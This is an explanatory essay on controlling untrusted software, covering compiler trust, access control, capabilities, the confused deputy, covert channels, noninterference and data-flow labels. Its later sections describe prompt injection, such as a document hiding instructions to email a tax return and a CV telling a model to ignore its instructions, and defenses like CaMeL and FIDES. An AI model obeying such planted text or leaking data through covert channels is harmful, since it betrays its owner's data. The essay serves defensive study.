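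The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The unrelated compiler does not have to be trustworthy, as long as it contains no trick that affects this test. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation gives a formal proof of the method and reports trials on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and one that he had deliberately corrupted.

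Passing the test shows that the source code accurately represents the compiler, but not that the source is harmless. In Wheeler's example, people discovered in 2016 that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly inserted usage-tracking calls into the programs it compiled. His test would not normally catch that, though people with access to the compiler's source could find it by reading the code. Hardware is harder to check because there is no easy way to tell whether two chips are identical.

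Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to ordinary programs. Developers arrange their work so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and several people then compile it independently. If an intruder has tampered with the official builder's machine, the official download won't match the others. But everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised file, so Wheeler's test is a useful companion. The comparison also misses malicious code in the source itself. In the Keenadu case, Kaspersky's researchers thought a malicious component had entered this way, and independent builders who included it would all have produced the same infected firmware.

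### Adding up the damage

These limits fit into a simple sum:

*total damage = damage rate × time to notice and stop + cost of restoration + irreversible loss*

The last term covers only one-off harm that neither a quicker stop nor a restoration would have avoided, so that no loss is counted twice. At Knight, the damage rate was so high that 45 minutes accounted for almost all of the loss. For CrowdStrike's customers, the cost of restoration mattered much more than the 78 minutes during which the update was available. If the firmware is infected, an owner can pay for a restoration while the damage continues at the same rate.

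With the converter, how soon the owner notices the uploads matters much more than how thorough her remedy is. Suppose she converts two documents a week and reads about the uploads after 40 weeks. By then, the developers have 80 documents. Unplugging the computer that evening protects the two she would have converted the following week. Reinstalling takes her an afternoon and recovers none of the 80. If she had found out after the first week, the same afternoon's work would have protected 78 of them.

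The reinstall may not even end the uploads. If she knows only that something on her computer is leaking data, she will put back the programs she finds useful, including the converter.

Coarse control works much better when a fault is easy to see, causes damage slowly and leaves no lasting loss. If a bad update makes the photo editor freeze the whole computer, restoring last week's backup may be enough. Reinstalling also does little harm on a machine that holds nothing unique, such as an office computer whose documents are on a server. It requires no diagnosis, so it can remove unidentified malware, provided the malware is in the part of the machine that gets erased.

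The commenter who brought up Knight rightly concluded that "Sometimes, corrigibility isn't enough," but the case supports only a narrow version of that claim. Knight's staff could correct their system throughout the 45 minutes, and stopping it ended the unwanted trading. They lacked a warning that someone would read, a rule for when to disconnect, and a limit that would block orders automatically. With any one of these, the same power to stop the system might have saved most of the $460 million.

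## Limiting what a program can reach

People shut down or reinstall a program after they notice a fault, and by then the converter may have uploaded 80 documents. Restricting a program in advance works even if nobody notices a fault. If the converter cannot open the owner's tax return, it cannot upload the file. Operating systems already restrict access to files, but on desktop computers they mostly set the limits per user rather than per program.

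### How an operating system decides

Every request to open a file goes through a reference monitor. *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity*, by Abadi, Birrell and Wobber, describes the monitor as a trusted piece of code that makes all of a system's access decisions. It receives the requester's identity, the file or device they want, and the operation to perform on it, then looks up whether to allow the request.

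The record it consults is like a table. Suppose the home computer has one account for its owner and another for her son.

| Account | Tax return | Holiday photos |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, write | read, write |
| Son | nothing | read |

If the son tries to save a change to a holiday photo, the monitor finds no "write" in his row and blocks the change. Systems such as Windows and Linux store the table by column, so each file has an access control list of the users and groups who may use it.

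The converter has no row of its own. When the owner runs it, its requests carry her identity, so the monitor checks her row and lets the converter read the tax return. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) describes the result as "an application you run can do anything you can do". Abadi and colleagues object that this design gives every program in a session "the user's full trust", which might have made sense once but does not on a machine that may also be running adware.

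An obvious fix is to put programs in the table as well as people. In a design Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, a request carries the user's name and the chain of programs that led to it, starting with the login program. The list on the tax return could then allow access only to the owner, and only when she is using her accounting program. This would keep the converter away from files it never needs. It works less well for the files she wants to convert, because somebody has to write the lists before she chooses those files.

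### Permission and authority

A program can also do more than its entries in the table show. Suppose the converter has no permission to use the network, but the email program does and will send any file another program passes to it. The converter can then send a contract to its developers through the email program. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which is everything it can cause, directly or through other programs. Here the converter has the authority to send data over the network without having permission to use it.

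Authority can also be narrower than the permission behind it. Habitat Chronicles explains that an ordinary Unix user typically has no permission to change the system's password file, but can run `passwd`, a command that has that permission and uses it to change the user's own password. That permission would also let the command delete the whole file, but its programmers gave users no way to make it do that.

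According to the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the power its job requires. Miller and Shapiro argue that this limit should apply to a program's authority, which includes what it can get other programs to do, and not just to its own permissions. Their example is Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks, and perhaps save a game in a file the player chooses. On an ordinary desktop, it can also search the player's email for interesting items and sell them on eBay without breaking any of the system's rules.

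By this standard, the converter should be able to read only the document its owner picked, write one PDF and contact one address for updates. Even then, it could send the document out over the update connection.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Some programs need more power than the people who use them, which creates a different problem. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" because he changed inessential details.

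Tymshare's customers could run a compiler from a directory called `SYSX` and give it the name of a file for debugging output. To learn which language features people used, the company also had the compiler record statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in `SYSX`, which also held the billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.

A customer who had learned the name of the billing records file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for the file's directory, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

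Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, which is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The compiler got some permissions from the customer and some from the company, but its request to open a file did not specify which set it was using. The operating system therefore granted the request if either set was enough.

Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers sometimes had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse any name containing `SYSX`, but that directory did not exist when programmers wrote the compiler's output code, and some people had legitimate access to it. If it refused only `(SYSX)BILL`, somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared there.

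Tymshare instead added a way for a program to "switch hats", or state whose authority it was using for a request. This solved the original case, but some applications needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Lists that name programs would not have been enough either. The compiler had no reason to touch the billing file, so Tymshare could have left it off that file's list. But the compiler had to write to the statistics file, so a customer who supplied the name `(SYSX)STAT` could still have destroyed the statistics. The design by Abadi and colleagues does let a program adopt a separate role for some of its work, but this is close to switching hats, and the compiler's programmers would have to use the right role every time.

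### Passing a file instead of its name

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the output file. The compiler would use the company's capability to record statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. The customer could not direct the output to the billing file, because she would have no capability for that file.

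Two Unix commands show the difference. Both copy the contents of file `a` into file `b`:

`cp a b`

`cat < a > b`

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes `cp` the two file names as text. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. This is ambient authority, which a program can use just by naming a target.

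When a user copies a file with `cat < old > new`, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and passes it two file descriptors, or references to the open files. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without needing either file's name. Miller and Shapiro point out that these descriptors are all the access `cat` needs for this job, but an ordinary Unix system runs it with all of the user's permissions. A capability system would keep the descriptors and remove the other access, which is why they think such systems differ from today's mainly in what they remove. The file-picking window in Roesner's user-driven access control works in much the same way for people who use a mouse.

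A program can pass a capability on, which worries people who are used to access control lists. Habitat Chronicles concedes that nobody can then be sure who has access, but argues that lists have the same problem because people share passwords. In the author's experience, almost every secretary knows the boss's password. With a capability, the boss could share only the calendar instead of everything the password opens.

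Someone who may want to withdraw access later can hand over an intermediary instead of the original capability. The intermediary forwards each request to the real file or device until its creator switches it off. It can also forward only some kinds of request, so that the recipient can, for example, read a file but not change it.

If a PDF converter held a revocable capability for network access, the owner could cut off that access and the converter would go on making PDFs. An automatic controller could do the same, but it would still need a signal that the converter's uploads were unwanted.

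### Predicting whether a right will leak

Access rights change as people share files and install programs, so an owner might want to know whether a file converter could ever gain access to her tax return. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer every such question.

They modelled a system as a table of rights, like the one for the home computer, together with a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command can check whether certain rights are in the table. If they are, it carries out a list of simple steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. The following command, lightly adapted from their paper, lets the owner of a file share it:

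```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A right "leaks" when a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. Some leaks are harmless, such as when a user shares a file with a friend. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could leak a particular right.

A table of rights can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one cell of the tape, and its rights record the symbol in the cell and whether the machine is reading it. The commands change these rights just as the machine would change its tape, and add a new row when the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict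 whether any Turing machine would reach its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method for predicting leaks in all systems. According to Miller and Shapiro, people often misread it as meaning that nobody can ever predict leaks. Harrison and colleagues warned that it should not discourage people from proving particular systems safe. They also gave a method that works whenever each command makes only one change. Such a command cannot both create a file and give someone a right to it, so creating more and more files does not help an attacker, and the search for a leak can stop after a limited number of steps.

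Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof for these restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deleting a right could never contribute to a leak, but a right that is already in a cell can leak there only after somebody deletes it. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and both its conclusion and the main theorem still hold. The restricted systems are still of little practical use, as Harrison and colleagues admitted. Even creating a file on Unix takes two changes in their model, one to create the file and one to record its owner.

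Capability systems have a more useful restriction. Apart from what it creates for itself, a program can gain a capability only from another program that has that capability and can already communicate with the first program. If no chain of such connections runs from the converter to the tax return, the converter will never gain access to it through the system's official routes. If there is a chain, the converter might gain access, and somebody has to examine what the programs along the chain do. Miller and Shapiro cite at least three systems for which researchers have shown that safety is decidable.

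### Web pages as islands

A commenter on Pearson's essay gave the web browser as a working example of control: "We load random untrusted programs, and they mostly behave ok." The commenter thought it might be useful to ask why browsers were so far ahead of desktop operating systems.

In his reply to this comment in *Defining the normal computer control problem*, Pearson blamed two features of desktop design. He blamed ambient authority because it leads to confused deputies. He also blamed the global namespace, a set of names that all programs share, such as the paths of files on a disk. He thought browsers had improved on the global namespace because web pages could not interact, so each was "a little island".

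Ambient authority seems a more basic fault than shared names. A shared name does no harm if a program can't use it to gain access. The converter could have the exact location of the tax return and still be unable to open it. On an ordinary desktop, though, the converter can open the file once it has the name, because it runs with its user's permissions.

Browsers separate pages by the site they come from, so a script from a news site cannot read a bank's page in another tab. Many browsers also use site isolation, running pages from different sites in separate processes so that the operating system keeps their memory apart. This makes it harder for a malicious page that exploits a browser flaw to read the bank's data. It also makes the page's process a sandbox, where a program can reach only a listed set of resources.

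Pearson's "can't interact at all" was too strong, and he mentioned one exception himself, cross-site request forgery. Someone logged in to their bank visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that identifies the customer, so the request looks genuine. Habitat Chronicles classes this as a confused deputy problem, because the browser uses the customer's authority on behalf of an attacker. Pearson said sites were reducing the problem by being more careful about which requests they accept. For example, a bank can put a secret value in its transfer form and reject any request without it. The malicious page cannot read the form, so it cannot supply the value.

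Pearson noted that the separation also makes some tasks hard and leaves users very reliant on external servers. On a desktop, a photo editor and an email program can use the same picture on the disk, but two websites usually have to exchange it through their companies' computers. A converter on a website cannot search the user's disk, but if it converts documents on its server, the user has to upload a document to convert it.

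### Phone apps that got around their permissions

Android gives each app its own user ID, as if each app were a different user. The reference monitor can then deny one app's request while granting another's, even though the same person runs both. This removes much of the ambient authority that programs have on a desktop.

Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, tested how well the barriers held. They ran more than 88,000 apps from the American Google Play store on a modified version of Android, recorded what each app sent over the network, and looked for data that the app had no permission to read. In a later article, Reardon and colleagues wrote that they had assumed the permission system was sound and were checking for bugs in their own tools.

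| What apps obtained | How they obtained it | Apps caught | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal a phone's location | Reading a system file that no permission protected | 5 | 355 |
| The phone's own hardware address, which can identify it even after a factory reset | A low-level system request made by the Unity game engine | 42 | 12,408 |
| The phone's IMEI, a permanent serial number | Reading it from the memory card, where an app with permission had stored it | 13 | 159 |

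Researchers also found that Shutterfly, a photo app, took past locations from the data attached to users' pictures. Libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, passed the phone's IMEI, a unique identifier, between apps by using the memory card as a covert channel, a route never meant to carry that data. An advertising library called OpenX first tried to get the router's address with permission, and read it from an unprotected file only when Android refused.

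The figure of 42 was too low. After publishing the paper, the researchers realised that the version of Android they had used gave a fake hardware address to every app that requested it officially. All 711 apps that had sent the real address must therefore have bypassed the permission system. That is still under 1% of the apps tested. An automatic tool had operated the apps with random taps and swipes, which would have missed some behaviour, so the true number could be higher. The counts of apps containing the code may overstate how many use it, because an app may never run it.

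Google paid the researchers for reporting the flaws. Android 10, released later in 2019, stopped ordinary apps from reading the network file and the IMEI, and required a separate permission to read locations stored in photos. But blocking known routes does not prevent people from finding others. Local Mess, disclosed in 2025, passed data through localhost, which apps could use without asking the user.

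A sandbox around a whole app also doesn't separate the pieces of code inside it. Developers often include other companies' libraries for advertising or crash reports, and these inherit every permission the user gives the app. Reardon and colleagues found that one advertising company, StartApp, told developers that adding permissions such as location would improve performance. If a user lets a weather app read her location for the forecast, an advertising library in the same app can read it too. Android would have to enforce a boundary inside the app to keep her location from the library while still letting the forecast use it.

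### Instructions hidden in a document

Confused deputies have become a serious problem again with AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and takes actions on a computer. Suppose the home computer's owner asks an agent to sort her documents, and one of them contains hidden instructions to email her tax return to a stranger. The agent may follow them, using its access to her files and email on the stranger's behalf. This attack is called prompt injection.

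*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve an interview. The candidate has no access to the system, but the model reads the sentence along with the recruiter's instructions.

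The title draws a comparison with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which parts are data or train the model to give priority to its instructions, but David C expects these measures only to make attacks harder. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the command.

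He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could keep its two sources of authority apart once it had a separate capability for each. Separate capabilities for files and email don't have the same effect for an agent, because the model still decides when to use them, and the hidden text can influence that decision. Capabilities can only limit the damage, since an agent with no capability for sending email cannot email the tax return even if the model is misled.

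David C recommends limits of this kind, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools its owner would let strangers use. This is a severe restriction, because people want an assistant that can read a stranger's message and then add a meeting to their calendar. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to allow more of these uses while still relying on rules outside the model.

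Prompt injection appears to be a widespread concern, but there is less evidence about how often it succeeds. David C says that people regularly report attacks on systems that use generative AI, and that OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first for applications built on language models. Neither his account nor the ranking gives a rate of successful attacks. He says a wave of breaches "may follow" if developers add AI to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

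### Why capabilities have spread slowly

Most computers still do not rely on capabilities, which is odd if they solve a problem that people have understood since the 1970s. When LessWrong members discussed this in 2009, one who worked on cryptography thought the idea sounded good and wondered whether inertia was to blame or whether capabilities had drawbacks that their supporters tended not to publicise. Another suggested that inertia was partly to blame, but that capabilities also required more interaction and understanding from users, although good design could reduce this. A participant knew of no active project that used capabilities throughout an operating system, though there was plenty of work on programming languages.

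The burden on users is probably not the main obstacle, since choosing a file in a window takes the same clicks whether the program receives a name or a capability. Efficiency does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage, but found that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Hardy's evidence comes from KeyKOS, which his own company made, so it is not independent.

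Ambient authority persists partly because existing programs expect to open files by name, as `cp` does, and an operating system that removed this ability would break many of them. One that kept it for compatibility would keep the ambient authority too. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

Capability-based operating systems have succeeded mainly where there is less old software to support. In 2017 Habitat Chronicles reported that one of them, seL4, which has a mathematical proof that its code works as specified, was making promising progress in military avionics. A flight computer runs a few programs written for it, so its makers can start afresh. Several successors to KeyKOS aimed at wider use, but most lacked resources and had little effect.

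Ordinary computers also use capabilities through WebAssembly, a format for running code in a sandbox. The code starts with no access to anything outside the sandbox and can use only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. *PoMP and Circumstance*, a forum post about least privilege for AI agents, describes WebAssembly as increasingly popular for plugins but says developers often give a plugin more access than it needs. In the post's example, a plugin displays web pages and can create links to any address. If the plugin also holds private data, it can put that data into a link's address, and the data leaves the computer when the user clicks the link. The post proposes giving the plugin a narrower function that refuses arbitrary addresses, but a developer has to think of that function and write it.

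## Stopping data from leaking out

The converter can leak a document through its update connection even under least privilege. The operating system could search outgoing messages for sentences from the document, but an encrypted copy contains none of those sentences, and legitimate programs encrypt their messages too.

The converter can leak the document only if it has access to both the document and the network. It doesn't need the network, at least while it converts. But a photo editor that uploads pictures to an online album needs access to both the pictures and the network.

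### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes this difficulty on shared computers. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. Lampson assumed that access control already limited the service to reading what the customer gave it. The service could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Bad output gives the customer evidence for a complaint, but after a leak there is generally "no indication" that anything went wrong. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. The converter closely fits Lampson's description of a service.

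He sorted the possible routes into three kinds.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | With the converter |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes to a file that its owner can read later | It leaves a copy of a contract where another of its developers' programs will look |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service, which its owner has to see | The update check |
| Covert | The service's effect on how fast the computer runs | The timing of anything the developers can observe |

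Researchers now usually count storage channels as covert too. Lampson's storage category includes messages between programs, so it would cover the route Meta and Yandex used in Local Mess.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise it could collect one customer's data and hand it over when its owner next ran it. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical, since a program needs the operating system even to read a file. He proposed instead that every program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. Under that rule, the converter could not leak a contract by passing it to the email program.

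He proposed that the customer should decide everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, much as a company fills in a purchase order. The operating system would have to make the service's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, slowing the service down if necessary.

The home computer could apply these rules. The operating system would start a fresh copy of the converter for each document, with no network connection, and would check for updates itself by sending the same request at the same hour every day. The uploads would stop and the owner would still get her PDFs, which is subtle control in the demanding sense. The PDF could still leak data. If the converter hid a paragraph there that she had deleted from the document, anyone she sent the PDF to could recover it. But a converter with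 no memory could not add text from her other documents.

Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His list contained the kinds he had been able to think of.

### How much a slow channel can carry

If closing a channel is too burdensome, Lampson suggested limiting how much data it can carry. Data is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Even a noisy channel can carry data reliably if the sender repeats or encodes it suitably, though the transfer may be very slow. The table is based on an assumed rate of one bit a second and eight bits for each character.

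| Secret | Size in bits | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| A 3-megabyte photograph | 24 million | About 278 days |

A limit of one bit a second therefore protects the photograph fairly well but hardly protects the key. The harm also does not depend on how much data leaks, since a thief who already has someone's encrypted files needs only the key to read them.

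Suppose the converter still does its own update check, but the operating system fixes the wording and allows only one check a day. If the converter can choose only whether to send the check, it can leak at most one bit a day, and leaking the 256-bit key would take 256 days. If the developers can also see the minute when the check arrives, the converter has 1,440 times to choose from each day. That choice can carry more than ten bits, so leaking the key would take only 25 days. The operating system should therefore choose the time of the check as well as its wording.

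Controlling time is much harder inside a busy computer. Lampson considered it straightforward in principle, though inefficient. Steven Lipner examined this inefficiency in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that operating systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Each program would need its own artificial clock that depended only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure this could work, because users can also sense time without the computer.

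### A definition that needs no list of channels

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the absence of leaks in terms of what outsiders can observe, without mentioning particular routes. They called this property noninterference. For the converter, it means that nothing outsiders see can depend on what the document contains.

Write `view(d, p)` for everything an outsider can observe when the converter runs on document `d`. The letter `p` stands for public circumstances, such as the date and the converter's version number. The converter satisfies noninterference if, for any two documents `d1` and `d2` and any `p`,

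`view(d1, p) = view(d2, p)`

If the update check looks the same whether the owner converted a tax return or a shopping list, the developers cannot use it to learn which one it was. Its timing must also be the same if an outsider can measure it. Somebody has to decide what outsiders can measure, so applying the definition still requires judgement.

Goguen and Meseguer wrote about several people giving commands to one machine. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out their definition in a form that comes, slightly simplified, to

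`output(w, a) = output(purge(w), a)`

Here `w` is any sequence of past commands, `a` is the outsider's next command, and `purge(w)` is `w` without the commands of the people whose activity is secret. The outsider must get the same answer to `a` as if those people had never used the machine.

Nobody could check every possible sequence one by one. Rushby presents a theorem, based on Goguen and Meseguer's later work, that reduces the task to checking single steps. The first move is to group together all the states of the machine that look alike to the outsider. Three conditions are then enough:

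1. States that look alike give the outsider the same answers.
2. A secret user's command never moves the machine to a state that looks different.
3. Any given command, applied to two states that look alike, leads to two states that look alike.

If each step preserves the outsider's view, so does any sequence of steps. This gives engineers a practical way to prove that a system keeps secrets, but they need an exact description of how the system works, and the converter's owner has only its machine instructions.

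### Why a leak is harder to stop than a deletion

In *Defining the normal computer control problem*, Pearson guesses that leaks are harder to stop than collisions with desks. This guess also has a mathematical basis, which holds even for an automatic monitor that sees every step a program takes.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. These include reference monitors, firewalls and most other protections in operating systems. Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done so far in this run, not what it will do later or would have done with different data. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" must never happen, where the bad thing can be detected after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone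 later.

| Rule | What it takes to show a violation |
|---|---|
| Never delete this file | One run, up to the attempt to delete it |
| Answer every request within ten seconds | One run, up to the eleventh second of waiting |
| Answer every request eventually | No finite part of a run, since the answer might still come |
| Never let outsiders' view depend on this document | At least two runs, with different documents |

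Suppose two converters both search each document for the word "confidential" so that they can print a stamp on confidential PDFs. The first sends its developers a message after every conversion, and the second sends the same message only if it has found the word. Given a confidential contract, both programs carry out the same steps and send the same message, but only the second program's message reveals that the contract is confidential. A monitor watching this run cannot distinguish the programs, because they behave differently only on documents that don't contain the word.

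Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of rules like the last one in the table. An ordinary rule specifies which single runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which whole systems are acceptable, based on the set of all their possible runs, so it can require one run to match another. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that no rule about single runs could express. They did not claim to have proved this for all such policies, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as one.

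They also describe a way to turn some of these comparisons back into an ordinary rule. An analyst treats two copies of a program as one larger program and gives them the same public data but different secrets. "The two copies must never look different to an outsider" is then a rule about a single run of the larger program. To prove that the program follows the rule, the analyst has to reason about all pairs of secrets. Testing a few pairs can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. For example, the second converter would pass every test until someone included a document containing the word "confidential".

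Secrecy also causes trouble for a controller that removes behaviours one at a time, as Pearson hoped to do. Removing behaviours can make a program leak a secret, even though it cannot make a program start deleting a file it never deleted before. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it keeps the secret by a definition that considers only possible outputs. If a controller removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret.

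Pearson's hunch is therefore right about complete protection, with two qualifications. A monitor can't catch some visible faults either, as the third rule in the table shows, though adding a time limit fixes that one. And many real leaks are crude enough to detect without information about other runs, such as when a program copies a document straight to the network.

### Tracking data with labels

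A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block every attempt to send.

This rule would work quite well for the converter, which could check for updates when it starts and lose network access as soon as it opens a document. The rule would also have to cover programs acting on the converter's behalf and files where it had saved text earlier. But it would block a harmless message containing only the version number, and it would stop the photo editor from uploading any picture it had opened. Schneider notes that the strictest rule, which doesn't let the program run at all, also prevents every leak.

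Labels allow finer distinctions. The system labels the contract as secret, gives the same label to anything a program computes from labeled data, and blocks labeled data from the network. The converter could then send its version number at any time, provided the system could tell that the number did not come from the contract.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of this for Android phones that reported leaks but did not block them. It marked data from sources such as the location sensor and the address book, with room for 32 kinds of mark. When marked data left the phone, TaintDroid recorded the kind of data, the app that sent it and where it went. Earlier systems that tracked every processor instruction made programs run 2 to 20 times slower. TaintDroid instead tracked the variables in an app's code and used one combined mark for each message between apps,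 so it slowed a test of pure computation by only 14%. Using one mark per message made the tracking less precise. If a message contained a location and a greeting, the receiving app's copy of the greeting carried the location mark too.

The researchers tested 30 popular apps, chosen at random from those that used the location, camera or microphone. TaintDroid correctly flagged 105 transmissions of marked data. The researchers classed 37 of them as clearly legitimate and the other 68, which came from 20 of the apps, as potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Seven collected the phone's device ID, and some of these also collected the phone number and the SIM card's serial number.

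Enck, Gilbert and colleagues repeated the test in September 2012 and reported the results in a longer version of *TaintDroid* (2014). Only 20 of the apps still existed, and a similar share of them handled data suspiciously. These results are now old, and the sample contained only apps that used sensitive data, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for apps in general. But the work did show that label tracking could run on an ordinary phone and find leaks that the permission screens did not reveal.

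A similar tracker on the home computer, set up to mark documents, could have reported the converter's first upload. That report would have warned the owner in the first week, when 78 of the 80 documents were still safe.

This assumes that the converter's developers did nothing to avoid the tracker. TaintDroid tracks data as a program copies it or calculates with it, but not the decisions a program bases on it. The converter that contacts its developers only about confidential documents sends them no text from any document, so TaintDroid does not mark its message. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and Enck and colleagues acknowledge it as a fundamental limitation. They argue that using implicit flows to evade tracking is evidence of malicious intent, and that tools that analyse a program's code without running it may be able to detect these flows. Such tools can examine the branch that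 a program did not take, so Schneider's result about monitors does not apply to them.

### Letting some information out on purpose

The 37 legitimate transmissions illustrate a different problem, which is that a label shows where data came from but not whether the data's owner wants it sent to a particular destination. A weather app must send a location to get a local forecast, but strict noninterference would forbid it.

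Even a login screen leaks some information about the secret it protects. When a phone rejects a guess at a four-digit PIN, the guesser learns that one of the 10,000 possibilities is wrong. This is a leak by the strict definition because the response depends on the secret. A phone that gave the same response to every PIN would make the PIN useless, so designers limit the number of guesses instead. An attacker with three guesses at a randomly chosen PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, while one with unlimited guesses always succeeds.

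Encryption also breaks the strict rule. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give the example of a message that one user combines with another user's random string before an outsider sees it. If the string is truly random, the outsider learns nothing about the message, yet the arrangement violates noninterference because the message affects what the outsider sees. Nondeducibility, a weaker requirement, is met as long as the outsider cannot rule out any possible secret. The encrypted message meets it, but so does a message combined with a string that is all zeros 99% of the time, even though the outsider could then read the message with near certainty.

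Rushby describes another approach, letting information out only through particular trusted programs. In one example, an encryption device receives private messages and sends them to a public network. The text has to pass through the encryption unit, but the delivery address goes through a separate bypass because the network must be able to read it. In another example, documents can move from "top secret" to a lower classification only through a program called the downgrader. Rushby's formal rules can establish that no information goes around these programs. They don't determine what the programs themselves should let through, which he calls "a separate problem".

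On the home computer, a trusted "Send" window could act as the downgrader. The owner would choose a PDF and a recipient, and the operating system would release that file to that person. The converter could not send it anywhere else. This applies the idea of user-driven access control to outgoing data. The owner could not tell from the window whether the PDF contained hidden text, and the window would work very badly for a program that sends something every few seconds.

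### Labels for AI agents

AI agents raise the same questions, because they often need both private data and a way to send messages, and they can follow instructions hidden in a document. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits what such an agent can do by combining capabilities with data-flow tracking. It builds on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the pattern keeps untrusted data away from the language model that makes the plan. A second language model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools.

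Suppose the owner asks her agent to convert a contract and email the PDF to the accountant named in it. The first model plans the steps from her request alone, so an instruction hidden in the contract cannot add a step, but it could still mislead the second model into returning a stranger's address as the accountant's. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces a similar system, FIDES, that gives data one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. It would label the contract "secret" and the address "untrusted", because the address came from a document the agent had no reason to trust. Ordinary software outside the models could then refuse to send secret data to an untrusted address without the owner's approval.

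*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a newer system, ELBA, on the workplace-chat part of AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, even when the researchers turned off the enforcement of security rules, so the test cannot show how much the rules add. It also does not show that the same models would resist an attacker who kept rewording the instructions.

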